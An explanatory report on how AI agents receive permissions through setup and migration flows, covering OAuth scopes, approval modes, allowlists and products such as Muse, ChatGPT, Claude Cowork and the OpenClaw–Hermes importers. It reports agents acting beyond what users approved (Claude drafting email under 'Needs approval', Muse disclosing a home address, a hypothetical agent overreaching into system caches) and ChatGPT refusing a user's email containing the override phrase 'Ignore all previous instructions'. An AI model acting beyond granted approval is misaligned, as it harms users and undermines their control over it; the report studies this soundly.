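# How Setup and Migration Flows Grant Power to AI Agents

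## What does it mean to grant an agent power, and when does it happen?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act in accounts, files, browsers or devices. A chatbot can draft a message to the dentist, but an agent with access to the user's mailbox and calendar can also send it, read the reply and book the appointment. This difference depends more on what the user has connected than on the model itself. People often make these connections in a setup flow, the screens or questions they go through before first using an agent. A migration flow is a setup flow that copies data, settings, credentials or permissions from an earlier product.

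Granting an agent power means letting it do more without further help from the user. For that to happen, other services must accept the agent's requests, and the agent's own software must let it send them without stopping to ask.

### What an agent's authority consists of

Agents have no standard design, but *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual parts: a language model, a system prompt (the standing instructions that define the agent's job), a memory of past conversations and data, and a set of tools. A tool is software the model can call, such as a program that searches for flights. When a user asks for a flight, the agent picks the reservation tool, takes the user's name and date of birth from memory, draws up a plan and carries it out, perhaps asking only for the card number. The model only produces text, and the program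 around it turns some of that text into tool calls, so the model has no authority of its own.

Many tools use a connector, a link that lets an agent read from or act in another service, such as a mailbox or bank account. The service limits the connector by scope, a named range of access. Among the scopes Google publishes for Gmail, one is described as "View your email messages and settings", another as "Send email on your behalf", and the broadest lets a program read, compose, send and permanently delete all of a user's mail. Google puts sending in its "sensitive" class and reading in the stricter "restricted" class, which it defines by wide access to user data. That ranking suits agents less well than it suits apps that might leak a mailbox, because an email sent to the wrong person in the user's name is hard to take back, yet the scope that permits sending is in the less strict class.

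The approval mode is the setting on the agent's side that determines which actions the agent must ask about. Under per-action approval, the agent asks the user before each covered action. Under a standing grant, someone gives permission once, and it covers many later actions without a new question. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, has a manual mode that stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. It also has an auto mode with an automated reviewer, a model that approves or blocks actions in place of the user.

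An allowlist is a stored list of commands, people or sites that need no further approval. Users often add to it by answering individual approval prompts. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, offers "allow once" and "allow always", and choosing "allow always" writes an entry to a file. The sample entry in its documentation came from one search for the word "TODO", but it approves the search program itself, with no restriction on what the agent searches for next.

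### One click on "Allow"

Connectors to mail, calendars and files commonly use OAuth, the standard that lets one service act for a user on another. Hardt (2012) explains in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* that people used to give outside programs their passwords. Each program stored the password and had access to the whole account. The owner could revoke one program's access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other program. OAuth gives the program a separate credential instead. The user signs in with an authorization server that the service trusts, that server issues the credential, and the server that holds the data accepts it.

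Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps* sets out the sequence for a program on the user's own computer:

1. The program opens the browser at Google's authorization address and passes along the list of scopes it wants.
2. The user signs in, and Google shows a consent window with the program's name, the Google services concerned and a summary of the scopes.
3. The user grants all of the scopes, some of them, or none. (For programs that a company's administrators have marked as trusted, it is all or none.)
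4. Google returns a short code, which the program exchanges for an access token and a refresh token.

The developer writes the list in step 1. The user can strike items from it but cannot redraft them.

An access token is the credential a program holds after the user consents, and it works until it expires or someone revokes it. In Google's sample response, it lasts 3,920 seconds, a little over an hour. The program can keep its access for longer because a refresh token lets it fetch a new access token whenever the old one expires. Google always issues refresh tokens to installed programs, which can renew access without a prompt, even when the user is away. The short lifetime limits how long a stolen access token is useful, but the user's consent lasts until the user withdraws it or the refresh token expires.

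Some flows offer an end date. Google says users can sometimes share a single copy of the data, or give access for 30 or 180 days. One reason to want an end date is that people are often unsure how long they will keep using an application, according to Watson (2025) in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards.

To revoke access, the user opens the account's page of linked apps, selects the app, opens its details, chooses "Remove access" and confirms, as Google explains. This is easy, but the user has to think of doing it, whereas they had to get past the consent window to do something they wanted. Removal also stops only future access. Google's *Learn about linked apps* warns that the app may keep data it has already received, and removal does not recall mail that an agent has sent.

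The window omits limits that would matter for an agent, such as how many messages it may send, to whom, and for what purpose. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in another IETF draft, *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, that a scope is either granted or not and cannot carry a cap on rate, volume or time of day. They distinguish the general authority to book parks from proof that the user approved a particular park, for $25, on a particular date. Clicking "Allow" grants only the general authority. In one of their examples, Charlie connects a research agent to his subscription to a database of academic papers. The agent downloads hundreds of papers, which the scope does not prohibit. The database's operators mistake this for an attack, and Charlie temporarily loses access to his own account.

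### Four moments of granting

Installation or setup is the oldest point at which a person can grant access. On Android 5.1 and earlier, users granted an app its riskier permissions when they installed or updated it (Android Open Source Project). They had to approve the whole list or give up the installation (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012, *How to Ask For Permission*). According to Wu and colleagues, install-time permissions rest on the assumption that the developer knows before installation what the program will need. This was roughly true for most phone apps. A navigation app, for example, needs the location sensor when it is installed and will still need it a year later.

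The permissions an agent needs depend on what the user asks for and what its tools return. Chen and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic for Saturday. The assistant reads her calendar, checks the weather and searches nearby parks. By Tuesday afternoon it has found a place, and only then needs permission to book the park and write to her calendar. No one could have listed these permissions when Alice installed the assistant, so a developer who must name the scopes in advance has good reason to name broad ones.

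The likely result is over-permissioning, which means granting more access than the task needs or the user would want on reflection. It differs from overreach, in which an agent does more than the user asked for. In an example from Chen and colleagues, Diana tells a desktop agent to clean up her downloads folder. To be helpful, the agent also tries to clear caches across the whole system. That attempt is overreach, but whether it succeeds depends on the rights Diana gave the agent when she installed it.

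Migration is a separate moment because earlier permissions can carry over into a new system. Android 6.0, for example, began asking for risky permissions while the app was running, but permissions that apps had received under 5.x stayed in force after the update unless the user revoked them.

Android's newer runtime permissions are designed to be requested when the user first uses a feature. Google's *Permissions on Android* advises developers to ask as late as possible, so an app should request the microphone when the user presses the button for an audio message. Google gives similar advice for OAuth, where a program should not request calendar access until the user presses "Add to Calendar". The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connectors, has an equivalent for agents. If an agent's token lacks a scope, the service refuses the request and identifies the missing scope, and the agent's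 software then requests a broader token. The new request includes the scopes it asked for before, so a series of small additions can add up to a broad grant. The first connection may also grant more than the task requires, because the software requests every scope on the service's published list if the service doesn't specify which ones to request. Under the standard, that list is meant to be minimal, but whoever runs the service decides what it contains.

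Late questions have their own weakness. In the picnic example, Alice may not connect Tuesday's bare request to "book parks" with what she said on Monday, and Chen and colleagues observe that she could easily mistake it for a phishing attack.

The remaining option is to ask the user before each action. Felt and colleagues describe how this works on the iPhone when an app composes a text message. The system shows the message in editable form and sends it only when the user presses send, so approval is part of the task. But this requires the user to be present. A security app that should wipe the messages from a stolen phone needs permission in advance, and so does an agent that works for hours while its user is asleep. The number of questions is also a problem. Wu and colleagues argue that asking at runtime suits phones because an app uses only a handful of protected resources, while an agent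 may need several pieces of personal data for one request. Asking about all of them defeats the purpose of automation and risks approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many similar permission questions.

### How many actions does a click cover?

Suppose Nora connects her mailbox with one click, connects her calendar with a second, and accepts an automatic approval mode with a third. Over the next 30 days, her agent takes 25 actions a day in the mailbox and 15 in the calendar, for a total of 1,200. The mailbox click covers 750 of these actions, the calendar click covers 450, and the approval mode click covers all 1,200. Each action therefore depends on two clicks, one that connected the account and one that turned off requests for approval.

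Suppose Nora instead chooses per-action approval with her third click. The connectors still give the agent access to the same accounts, but she answers 1,200 approval requests over the month, one for each action. At five seconds each, that takes her 100 minutes.

Many real arrangements fall in between. Suppose 30 of the 40 daily actions belong to ten recurring kinds, and on the first day Nora answers "allow always" the first time each kind comes up. Her ten lasting answers cover 900 actions, and she answers for the other 300 one at a time.

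| Arrangement | Clicks at setup | Later answers | Actions last decided at setup | Actions last decided at first use | Actions decided one by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode | 3 | 0 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Allowlist that grows | 3 | 310 | 0 | 900 | 300 |
| Per-action approval | 3 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |

Nora may need fewer than three clicks. One token can cover several Google services, so mail and calendar can share a consent window. The third click is unnecessary where automatic mode is the default, as it now is when a programmer starts Claude Code in a terminal. If the agent ran round the clock on tokens that last 3,920 seconds, its software would renew each one about 660 times in the month without Nora seeing it.

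Counting every action equally is crude, because one ill-judged email to an employer matters more than relabelling 700 messages. Suppose four of the 40 daily actions are consequential, meaning that they send something to another person, spend money, or delete or disclose something. In a mode where the agent asked only about those four, Nora would get 120 questions in a month, and the other 1,080 actions would rest on the decisions she made at setup. She would have granted 90 per cent of the agent's power at setup if all actions are counted, but none of it if only consequential ones are.

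### A claim that evidence could refute

To test whether people grant agents their power at setup, we can find the last human decision that allowed each consequential action an agent performs in a month, and note when the person made it. The thesis is that most people who give an agent access to their accounts make more than half of these decisions during setup or migration, mostly by accepting what a screen proposes.

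The claim about timing is wrong if products, as people ordinarily run them, ask again before consequential actions, or if users commonly wait to connect their accounts until a task requires them. An automated reviewer can make a broad grant much less dangerous, but it does not make the last human decision happen later.

The claim about acceptance fails if people regularly change the proposed settings. It would also be weakened if an active choice, a question with no preselected option that the user must answer to continue, produced the same settings as a preselected box. The settings would then reflect what people want. Evidence of dark patterns would support the claim, since these are interface designs that use deception, pressure or obstruction to steer users towards a choice they would not otherwise make.

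Dating decisions this way counts a user who clicks "approve" 1,200 times without reading as having made 1,200 decisions. Along with the dates, we also need evidence on whether the later prompts ever change what happens. Even if no one ever refuses a prompt, that doesn't show that users are approving without reading, because the agent may have been right each time.

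## What do current setup flows ask for, and what do they switch on?

Meta released Muse, a personal agent for people with no technical experience, in the United States on 8 September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it runs on a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer in Meta's cloud with its own browser, and keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta built it to work for billions of people, so a default in its setup flow could affect far more users than a default in a programming tool.

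### What Muse asks for

How much Muse can do depends on what the user connects. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* reports that the services available at launch included Meta's own apps, Google Workspace, Ticketmaster, OpenTable, Spotify and Apple Health. Just before the launch, *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar* (Gangwar, 2026) described an App Store listing suggesting that Muse might also connect to bank accounts and card providers. The article added that Muse might simply read the statements that arrive by email. In that case, a user who connects a mailbox also gives Muse access to their financial information without being asked about it.

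Muse can also connect to services that aren't on its list of connectors by building its own connection, if the service has a public programming interface. According to the website tbreak, signing up requires a payment card even for free use, because usage can move on to a paid plan.

For mail, the user chooses whether Muse may only read messages or may also send them. Meta does not specify which option, if either, is selected by default. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can also limit a permission to a particular task, transaction or period of time, which can make it narrower than the OAuth scopes described earlier. By default, Meta can use the queries people send to its models, and those who object have to find the setting and turn it off.

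A second program, which Meta calls the Sentinel, runs on the same virtual machine and controls what leaves it. When Muse proposes an action, the Sentinel allows it, blocks it or passes it to the user. The actions it passes to the user include emails and purchases. Lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised go ahead without a question, because executives told Axios they did not want to risk approval fatigue by asking about every small step.

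If Muse works as Meta describes, the user approves each email before it goes out, which counts against the thesis that people grant most of an agent's consequential power at setup. But the user authorizes a search through ten years of mail just by connecting the mailbox. The Sentinel also has to classify actions as sensitive or not, and it may get this wrong. Among other incidents, researchers have since cited a September 2026 Guardian report that Muse gave a buyer its user's home address without permission.

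Users can disconnect a service or change its access at any time, and Meta gives them a record of everything the agent has done and plans to do. They can also avoid granting access to their whole inbox by giving the agent its own email address and passing it specific messages, as Bell (2026) explains in *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse*. It is unclear how many people will do this. The reviewer in TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data* called handing over his data "a fairly significant leap of faith" but did it anyway, granting access during setup. That day, Muse found an important message he had missed in his inbox, drafted a reply, edited it with him, and sent it once he had seen the text and decided to send it.

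### Five agents under test

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) checked how five commercial agents actually behaved in late May and early June 2026. Two were chatbots with connectors (Claude and ChatGPT), two were desktop agents (Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex), and the fifth was ChatGPT's agent mode, in which the model operates a remote browser.

The researchers set up each agent in a clean environment with a new account and looked through the menus for permission settings. They then gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account made for the experiment, and the desktop agents access to a local folder. They assigned tasks that needed those permissions, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated them in a fresh session under each available setting. Finally, they revoked the permissions and tried the tasks again to see whether the agents failed.

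This method can catch a setting that doesn't work as labeled. The code is closed, so the method can't explain why, and an agent may act differently on the next run. It also doesn't show what ordinary people choose, because two researchers tried every option in turn on an empty account, while ordinary users may be rushing to finish a task such as booking a dentist's appointment. All five products come from two companies, so Muse and OpenClaw are missing.

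In chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval before every action that fell under a permission. Michael and Roesner found no way to turn off the prompts or approve anything in advance. Connecting an account gave ChatGPT access, but each covered action still needed its own approval, so the claim about timing was wrong for this product at that date. Some users disliked the prompts. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that ChatGPT asked before every change to a page in Notion, a program for notes and project plans. The changes were small, to fields such as "Sprint" and "Status", and the user approved all of them, so the prompts took time without affecting the outcome.

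ChatGPT's agent mode, by contrast, had no permission settings at all. The user could not approve or deny its actions, and it did things that needed permission in the chat, such as opening Gmail. A browser agent of this kind can use a website's ordinary pages as a person would, so it needs no connector and there is no list of scopes to read or refuse. The user decides to give the agent power when they start a task or sign in to a site, rather than at setup. After that, the agent continues on its own.

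Claude offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking, though most people would take that setting to mean that Claude always asks. The browser's log tagged the request as not requiring approval. When Michael and Roesner asked Claude why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the log is stronger evidence, and they reproduced the result at least three times in June and July. They reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

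The paper concludes that an automated reviewer sometimes decides for the user without notice. A draft does little harm, since it stays in the mailbox until someone sends it. But the user has no "always ask" setting, so the only way to prevent these automated decisions is to block the tool or disconnect it.

Once a user had let Cowork read or delete files in a folder, the user could not revoke that permission within the app. New sessions started without it, but old sessions stayed in the history and still had access when reopened. The app's own warning suggested otherwise. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, the only permanent remedies were the operating system's controls, where those exist, or uninstalling the app.

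Codex was the most transparent. Its automated reviewer was off by default, and the user could turn it on or off at any time. But the setting applied to every tool in the session, so a user could not, for example, let the reviewer handle file edits while deciding on network requests themselves.

Automated checks can also restrict what an agent can do. The researchers asked ChatGPT to send an email that began "Ignore all previous instructions", a phrase typical of prompt injection, in which someone hides commands for the agent in text it reads. ChatGPT refused, citing OpenAI's safety checks, even though the request came from the user.

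### What OpenAI has changed since June

By September 2026, ChatGPT no longer asked for approval before every action by default. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four permission levels. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before reading or changing anything. "Allow read actions" lets it read freely but requires it to ask before making changes. "Allow low-risk actions", which applies if no other policy does, approves low-risk actions automatically, while riskier ones may need confirmation or may fail. "Allow all actions" lets ChatGPT take any action the app supports without asking. Users can set their default level before connecting any account.

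That means setup now determines much more of what the agent can do without asking. In the earlier example, Nora's agent performs 1,200 actions a month, 120 of them consequential. If a permission covered all of them, ChatGPT would have asked her 1,200 times a month in June. If OpenAI draws the line between low and high risk where the example does, the new default asks her at most 120 times, and the other 1,080 actions depend on a setting she may never have opened.

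The rules for consequential actions are less clear. OpenAI's examples of actions that can need extra review include sending an email, deleting a file, making a purchase and sharing health information, which is close to this report's definition of consequential actions. But OpenAI says only that they "may require confirmation", so a user can't count on being asked each time. The approval card can also offer "Always allow" to people with personal accounts, though not for actions that require additional safety review. An answer given during a task then becomes a standing grant, much as "allow always" does in OpenClaw. The French company Mistral puts the same option in its agent, Work, between "Continue" and "Decline".

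On the connection screen, refusing permissions is harder than accepting them. Google's consent window lets users deselect individual permissions, but ChatGPT requires all the ones it requests. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* says that a user who leaves any out will see a message saying so and must start again, pressing "Select all" to accept the whole list at once. Someone who wants to grant less can connect fewer Google apps, but must still accept every permission for each app they connect. There may be a sound technical reason for this, because an action fails without the permission it needs.

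Connecting an app can turn on more than the user expected. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may use the connected data to suggest prompts before the user asks for anything, and if Memory is on, it may store new memories from that data. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that eligible users can also create tasks that run automatically when an event occurs, such as a Gmail message arriving. The user sets up such a task once, and after that other people's emails can trigger it.

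Disconnecting an app takes a few steps in the settings and stops future access. Past conversations, saved files and memories remain until the user deletes them separately. Changing an app from "Allow low-risk actions" to "Always ask" does not disconnect it. OpenAI keeps its access at Google or Microsoft, and the new setting only affects when ChatGPT stops to ask the user.

Codex's default permissions have stayed restrictive. In May, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex ran by default with no network access, was confined to the current workspace in most cases, and had the user review requests to go beyond those limits. By September, the desktop app had the same defaults. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes "Ask for approval" as always available, while automatic review and full access appear in the menu only after the user enables them in the settings. Enabling a mode does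 not select it, so the user has to take two steps before Codex stops asking them for approval. Automatic review has a model review the requests and keeps the workspace boundary, while full access removes both the boundary and the requests.

### The flows side by side

This table's rows for Claude, Cowork and agent mode follow Michael and Roesner. The other rows draw on what Meta and OpenAI have published and on launch coverage of Muse.

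| Agent and date | What it can connect to | What is on at the start | When it asks | Refusing compared with accepting | Ending access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse, Sept. 2026 | Meta's apps, Google Workspace, Spotify, Apple Health and others | Meta's use of queries | Before sensitive actions such as emails and purchases | Users can limit mail to reading, but must opt out of training | Disconnect any service |
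| ChatGPT in chat, Sept. 2026 | Gmail, Google Drive, Slack and many others | "Allow low-risk actions" | Before some higher-risk actions | Harder: omitting one Google permission stops the connection | Disconnect in settings, but memories and files remain |
| ChatGPT agent mode, June 2026 | Websites, through a remote browser | No permission settings | Never, in the test | Nothing to refuse | No permission to revoke |
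| Codex, Sept. 2026 | Local files, commands and the network | "Ask for approval" | Before using the internet or leaving the workspace | Easier: users must first enable the broader modes | Return to "Ask for approval" |
| Claude, June–July 2026 | Gmail, in the test | Approval by the user | Before most actions, with unannounced exceptions | "Blocked" sits beside "Always allow" | Revoke access to the tool |
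| Claude Cowork, June 2026 | Local folders | Approval by the user | When it needs a folder or wants to delete files | Accepting has no undo in the app | Operating system controls or uninstalling |

The table does not support the thesis in its simple form. Five of the six products initially ask the user about at least some actions, and Muse asks about the two kinds that people probably worry about most. Agent mode doesn't support the thesis either, since it has no setup decision. The supporting evidence is that the first connection mostly allows reading and routine changes, along with the direction ChatGPT moved between June and September.

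### What people select and what takes effect

Michael and Roesner's findings match those of Zhang and Wang's *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization*, an earlier survey of 18 web agents presented at the CHI 2026 conference. As Michael and Roesner summarise it, Zhang and Wang found that permission schemes were too coarse and that options for revoking access were deceptive or missing. They also found that the underlying system applied broader permissions than users chose in the interface.

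ChatGPT's settings show how such a gap can arise without deception. Suppose a cautious user connects Gmail and picks "Always ask", so that the screen shows the agent can do nothing without approval. OpenAI still holds a Google token for every permission on the list, because the connection would have failed otherwise. The setting therefore protects the user only if ChatGPT's own software enforces it. In the case of Claude's unrequested draft, the agent did not keep to the narrower choice made on screen. In Cowork, a user who starts a new task may believe the folder permission has ended, although the old session still has it.

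This gap makes decisions harder to count. A user who picked "Needs approval" has not approved in advance a draft they didn't ask for. But the last human act that made the draft possible was connecting the mailbox, so the method used here would date the decision to setup, even though the user had tried to keep it for later. Such actions support the claim about timing but weaken the claim that people accept what a screen proposes.

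Researchers have tried to design better ways for users to set an agent's permissions. Michael and Roesner started with 30 papers and proposals and kept the 21 that describe a concrete method. Eight had passed peer review, twelve were preprints and one was open-source software without a paper. Michael and Roesner sorted the systems by how a user states a rule, how the system turns the rule into an internal policy, and how it enforces the policy while the agent works.

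Twelve of the 21 try to spare the user effort. Six accept rules in ordinary language. Five ask for no rules and predict the policy from the user's request and the context, and the system by Wu and colleagues predicts it from a limited set of the user's past decisions. Eleven of the 21 write the policy in a precise form that a program can check. One of these, MiniScope, uses optimisation to compute the smallest set of permissions the agent needs, rather than granting everything offered, as "Select all" does.

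Twelve of the 21 systems enforce their policies deterministically, either with ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same action or by asking the user. The alternative is an automated reviewer, which can make mistakes or be manipulated by a prompt injection. No system fully combines low effort, exact rules and deterministic enforcement, though Michael and Roesner see no technical obstacle to doing so.

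Permissions are generally harder to change or revoke in the proposals than in the products. Only six proposals clearly let users do so after granting a permission, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Another two learn from each "allow" or "deny" and give users no way to prevent or undo that learning. Such a system would turn a careless first answer into a lasting rule, which is also the worst problem with granting broad permissions at setup.

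The thesis would be false for anyone who used the five systems that predict a policy from the request. Their users set no permissions at setup and answer no prompts about rules. If a user asks for a picnic on Saturday, the system works out that the task needs the calendar and the park's booking page but not the bank. The last human decision is the request itself. Commercial agents did not work this way in the walkthroughs. Their users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they had little control over.

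### When an employer decides

At work, the person who uses an agent often can't connect it themselves. New organisations on Microsoft 365 start with the setting "Let Microsoft manage your consent settings". Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies* specifies that, under this setting, employees can't let an outside program such as an agent read work mail, calendars or Teams chats unless an administrator consents.

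Microsoft tightened this default in stages. Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions* (2026) lists 36 permissions that employees can no longer grant by themselves. Microsoft blocked four of them, for broad access to files and sites, in August 2025. Another 24 followed in November 2025, when Microsoft began to require an administrator's approval for third-party apps that read Exchange and Teams content. The last eight, covering contacts, relevant people and tasks, followed in a rollout that Microsoft (2026) scheduled for June and early July. Existing consents stayed valid, so someone who let an agent read their task list in May 2026 can keep the connection, while a colleague who first tried in August needed an administrator's approval. Organisations that wrote their own policy are unaffected.

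The default has two gaps. The first is that employees can still connect six popular mail programs, including Apple Mail and Thunderbird, though none of the agents discussed here is on the list. *Manage App Consent Policies* (2026), a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that the exception was still there in late August. The second gap, which matters more for agents, is that the 36 permissions don't include Mail.Send, the permission to send mail. As the policy is written, an employee who can't let an agent read a single message may be able to let it write to customers in their name. Google also ranks permission to read Gmail messages as more sensitive than permission to send them.

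The agent's maker also sets defaults for organisations. In ChatGPT Business, apps are on unless an administrator turns them off, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. New Enterprise and Edu workspaces start with a selected set of apps enabled, and apps that OpenAI adds later are generally off until an administrator reviews them. The default for the same connector therefore depends on the plan. A small firm without a security team is the more likely buyer of Business, the plan with the looser default.

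When an administrator approves ChatGPT for Microsoft data, the request can cover several apps and applies to the whole organisation. The administrator can drop optional permissions in ChatGPT beforehand, but must disable selected actions to remove the permissions they require. Microsoft's confirmation screen then offers only "Accept" or "Cancel" for the whole request. After approval, the agent still can't act until someone enables the actions in ChatGPT, and employees may also have to connect their own accounts.

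This supports the thesis's claim about timing better than the consumer products do, because the administrator decides before any employee has a task in mind, and one click can apply to thousands of people. It does not show that administrators accept every request they are shown, since reviewing these requests is part of their job and some presumably do it carefully.

An employer's controls may also apply only within its own workspace. OpenAI gives the example of Alice, who works at Acme and tries to connect her work account to her personal ChatGPT. If Acme is an Enterprise customer, OpenAI can block this, but only if Acme verifies its domain and requests the restriction. The block covers a fixed list of apps and leaves existing connections in place. If Acme has not requested it, whether Alice can connect her account depends on the rules of the company that hosts her mail.

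## What carries over when a user moves to a new agent?

The setup flows described so far start with an agent that has no permissions. In a migration, the user brings over choices they made for a different program. The clearest example is migration between OpenClaw and Hermes, two open-source agents whose developers each publish an importer for the other's users.

OpenClaw became popular in early 2026 as an agent that runs continuously and takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Many similar agents followed, including Hermes from Nous Research, which appeared in February 2026 and drew growing interest from late April, according to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*. Many people who install Hermes therefore probably have OpenClaw on the same computer.

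### From detection to report

On a new installation, the Hermes setup program first checks for the folders that OpenClaw, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and a few other agents keep on disk. If it finds OpenClaw's, it shows the prompt "Import your setup from OpenClaw?" If it finds several agents, it then shows a checklist with all of them already ticked, according to Nous Research's *Import from Other Agents*.

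The question comes this early for a practical reason. In March 2026, Hermes contributor kshitijk4poor (2026) pointed out in *feat: offer OpenClaw migration during setup* that users had to get Hermes running before they could import the keys they needed to run it.

If the user says yes, the program installs the importer and previews everything it would copy. Nothing changes until the user confirms. In a copy of the code stored on 9 May 2026, which includes a change titled *harden OpenClaw import with plan-first apply, redaction, and pre-migration backup*, the last question was "Proceed with migration?" Answering yes transferred permissions, and yes was the default. The same code checked whether OpenClaw was still running, since two agents that share one Telegram token disconnect each other. If it was, the program asked "Continue anyway?" and the default was no.

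After the user confirms, the importer backs up the existing Hermes folder, copies the items and prints a report that counts what it migrated, what it skipped and what conflicted. An item conflicts if Hermes already has one with the same name. The importer now will not start if the preview contains conflicts, unless the user has asked it to overwrite the existing items. Previously, a user could confirm and get a partial migration that silently skipped every conflicting item.

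First-time setup handles conflicts differently. Hermes developer teknium1 found that Hermes wrote its default settings to disk just before the import, so the importer treated each of them as a conflict. The fix was to let the import overwrite them, on the grounds that a new installation has no user-chosen settings to lose. But one of those defaults is the approval mode, so the import can replace the mode Nous Research chose for new users.

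Migration in the other direction has much the same stages. OpenClaw's *Migrating from Hermes* describes a preview, a backup, the import and then a health check. During first-time setup, OpenClaw also keeps the imported files in a staging area until it confirms that the imported model connection works.

### What moves in each direction

This table follows the current guides. Nous Research's *Migrate from OpenClaw* covers the move to Hermes, and OpenClaw's *Migrate* and its guide for Hermes users cover the move back. Skills are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that show an agent how to do a task. Tool servers are programs that give an agent more tools through the Model Context Protocol.

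| Item | What Hermes does with OpenClaw's | What OpenClaw does with Hermes's |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Merges the entries and drops duplicates | Appends them to its own memory files |
| Skills | Copies them to a separate folder | Copies them with their settings |
| Tool servers | Copies the definitions | Copies the definitions, but asks before taking secrets stored in them |
| Messaging tokens | Copies them if the user includes secrets | Leaves them behind |
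| Lists of permitted users | Copies them | Leaves them behind |
| API keys | Copies keys on a fixed list if the user includes secrets | Copies keys on a longer list after a question with "yes" selected |
| Approval mode | Translates it | Leaves it behind |
| Command allowlist | Merges it with its own | Leaves it behind |

The last two rows are the most obvious permissions, but some of the others matter too. The list of permitted users determines who can give the agent instructions by chat. Before Hermes runs a dangerous command during a chat, it describes the command there and waits for a "yes", so someone on the list may be able to both request and approve a command. OpenClaw keeps a separate list of approvers for Telegram and Discord, but Nous Research's table of imported settings doesn't include an equivalent.

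Memory can also carry permissions. The importer's source code, *OpenClaw -> Hermes migration helper* (copy stored in July 2026), replaces the old agent's name with the new one throughout the memories so that the notes read naturally. But if OpenClaw had noted that "OpenClaw may answer the landlord without asking", Hermes would start with a note that Hermes may do so.

A migration can also require the user to make a new decision. Hermes copies the list of permitted WhatsApp users but can't copy the connection itself, so the user has to pair the account again by scanning a code.

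People who want to bring less can choose a preset called "user-data", which Nous Research describes as leaving out infrastructure settings. In the July code, however, it left out only two of the 35 kinds of item, both for secrets. Anyone who chose it to bring just their memories and notes would also have brought their approval mode and command allowlist.

### How approvals from one agent govern another

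Hermes's guide translates three values of OpenClaw's approval mode, and the July code handles all other values the same way. Nous Research's *Security* explains what each resulting mode does.

| Value in OpenClaw | Mode in Hermes | What Hermes does |
|---|---|---|
| "auto" | "off" | Runs commands without asking |
| "always" | "manual" | Asks before every command that matches a list of dangerous patterns |
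| "smart" | "smart" | Has a model approve low-risk commands, block dangerous ones and pass uncertain ones to the user |
| Anything else | "manual" | As above |

In "Off" mode, Hermes still refuses some catastrophic commands, such as wiping the whole disk, and applies any prohibitions the user has written. It also asks before a tool server exceeds a spending limit or a web page receives a payment card. Everything else runs, in every chat and scheduled job under that profile. Nous Research advises using the mode only in trusted environments.

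In OpenClaw, "auto" now means that commands on the allowlist run and an automated reviewer checks the others. According to OpenClaw, the reviewer can let a low- or medium-risk command run once, refuse it with a reason, or ask the user. After three refusals in a row, the decision goes to a human. OpenClaw promoted the mode in a post titled *Safer than yolo auto mode for exec approvals*. "Yolo" is slang for running an agent without any approvals, and Nous Research uses the same word for the behaviour that "off" produces. If the importer treated OpenClaw's "auto" as "off", it would remove the automated review.

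The importer probably doesn't make this risky translation on an up-to-date installation, because it reads "approvals.exec.mode", while current versions of OpenClaw store "auto" in "tools.exec.mode". In those versions, "approvals.exec.mode" only controls where approval requests appear. Its values are "session", "targets" and "both", and the July code would turn any of them into "manual" because the translation doesn't include them. The importer doesn't translate "tools.exec.mode" and only saves a copy for the user to look at. The risk therefore mainly concerns older or hand-edited configurations.

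If the importer finds no approval mode to translate, Hermes keeps its own default, "smart", and the user's choice in OpenClaw is lost. The default is stricter for someone who used OpenClaw's "full" mode, which runs commands without the ordinary approval questions. It is looser for someone who chose "deny", which blocks all commands on the computer, because a model can approve some commands in Hermes. Even in "manual" mode, Hermes runs commands that match no dangerous pattern without asking, and it skips the check altogether when it works inside a container such as Docker, on the reasoning that any damage stays inside. The import also carries over the Docker setting.

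The July code also overwrote Hermes's existing approval mode with the translated one. It treated a tool server with the same name as a conflict, but did not treat a different approval mode as one. The importer records the change in a line such as "Mapped 'auto' -> 'off'", which is accurate but only helps users who know what "off" means in Hermes.

OpenClaw keeps a separate command allowlist for each agent a person runs, such as one agent for work files and another for experiments. The July code merged all of these lists into Hermes's own list, which silently approves commands in all later sessions. OpenClaw can also limit an allowed program to certain arguments, but the code copied the program's pattern without that limit.

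Copied entries may approve less in Hermes than they did in OpenClaw. An OpenClaw entry usually gives a program's location, such as "/usr/bin/git", and approves that program with any arguments. A Hermes entry is the exact text of a command, a pattern with wildcards, or the name of a built-in rule, so a copied "/usr/bin/git" would match little beyond that exact text. The importer may also find an outdated list or none, because OpenClaw now keeps its approvals in a database and the importer still reads the older file.

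In the earlier example, Nora's ten "allow always" answers covered 900 of her agent's 1,200 monthly actions. Suppose all ten permissions work the same way in her new agent. She gave each one in response to a real request, but they now depend on a single "yes" to the import. Her last decision about those 900 actions therefore moves from first use to migration, even though the new agent can do nothing that the old one couldn't. This supports the claim about timing, but it is weaker evidence that people accept whatever a screen proposes, because the list came from Nora's own earlier answers.

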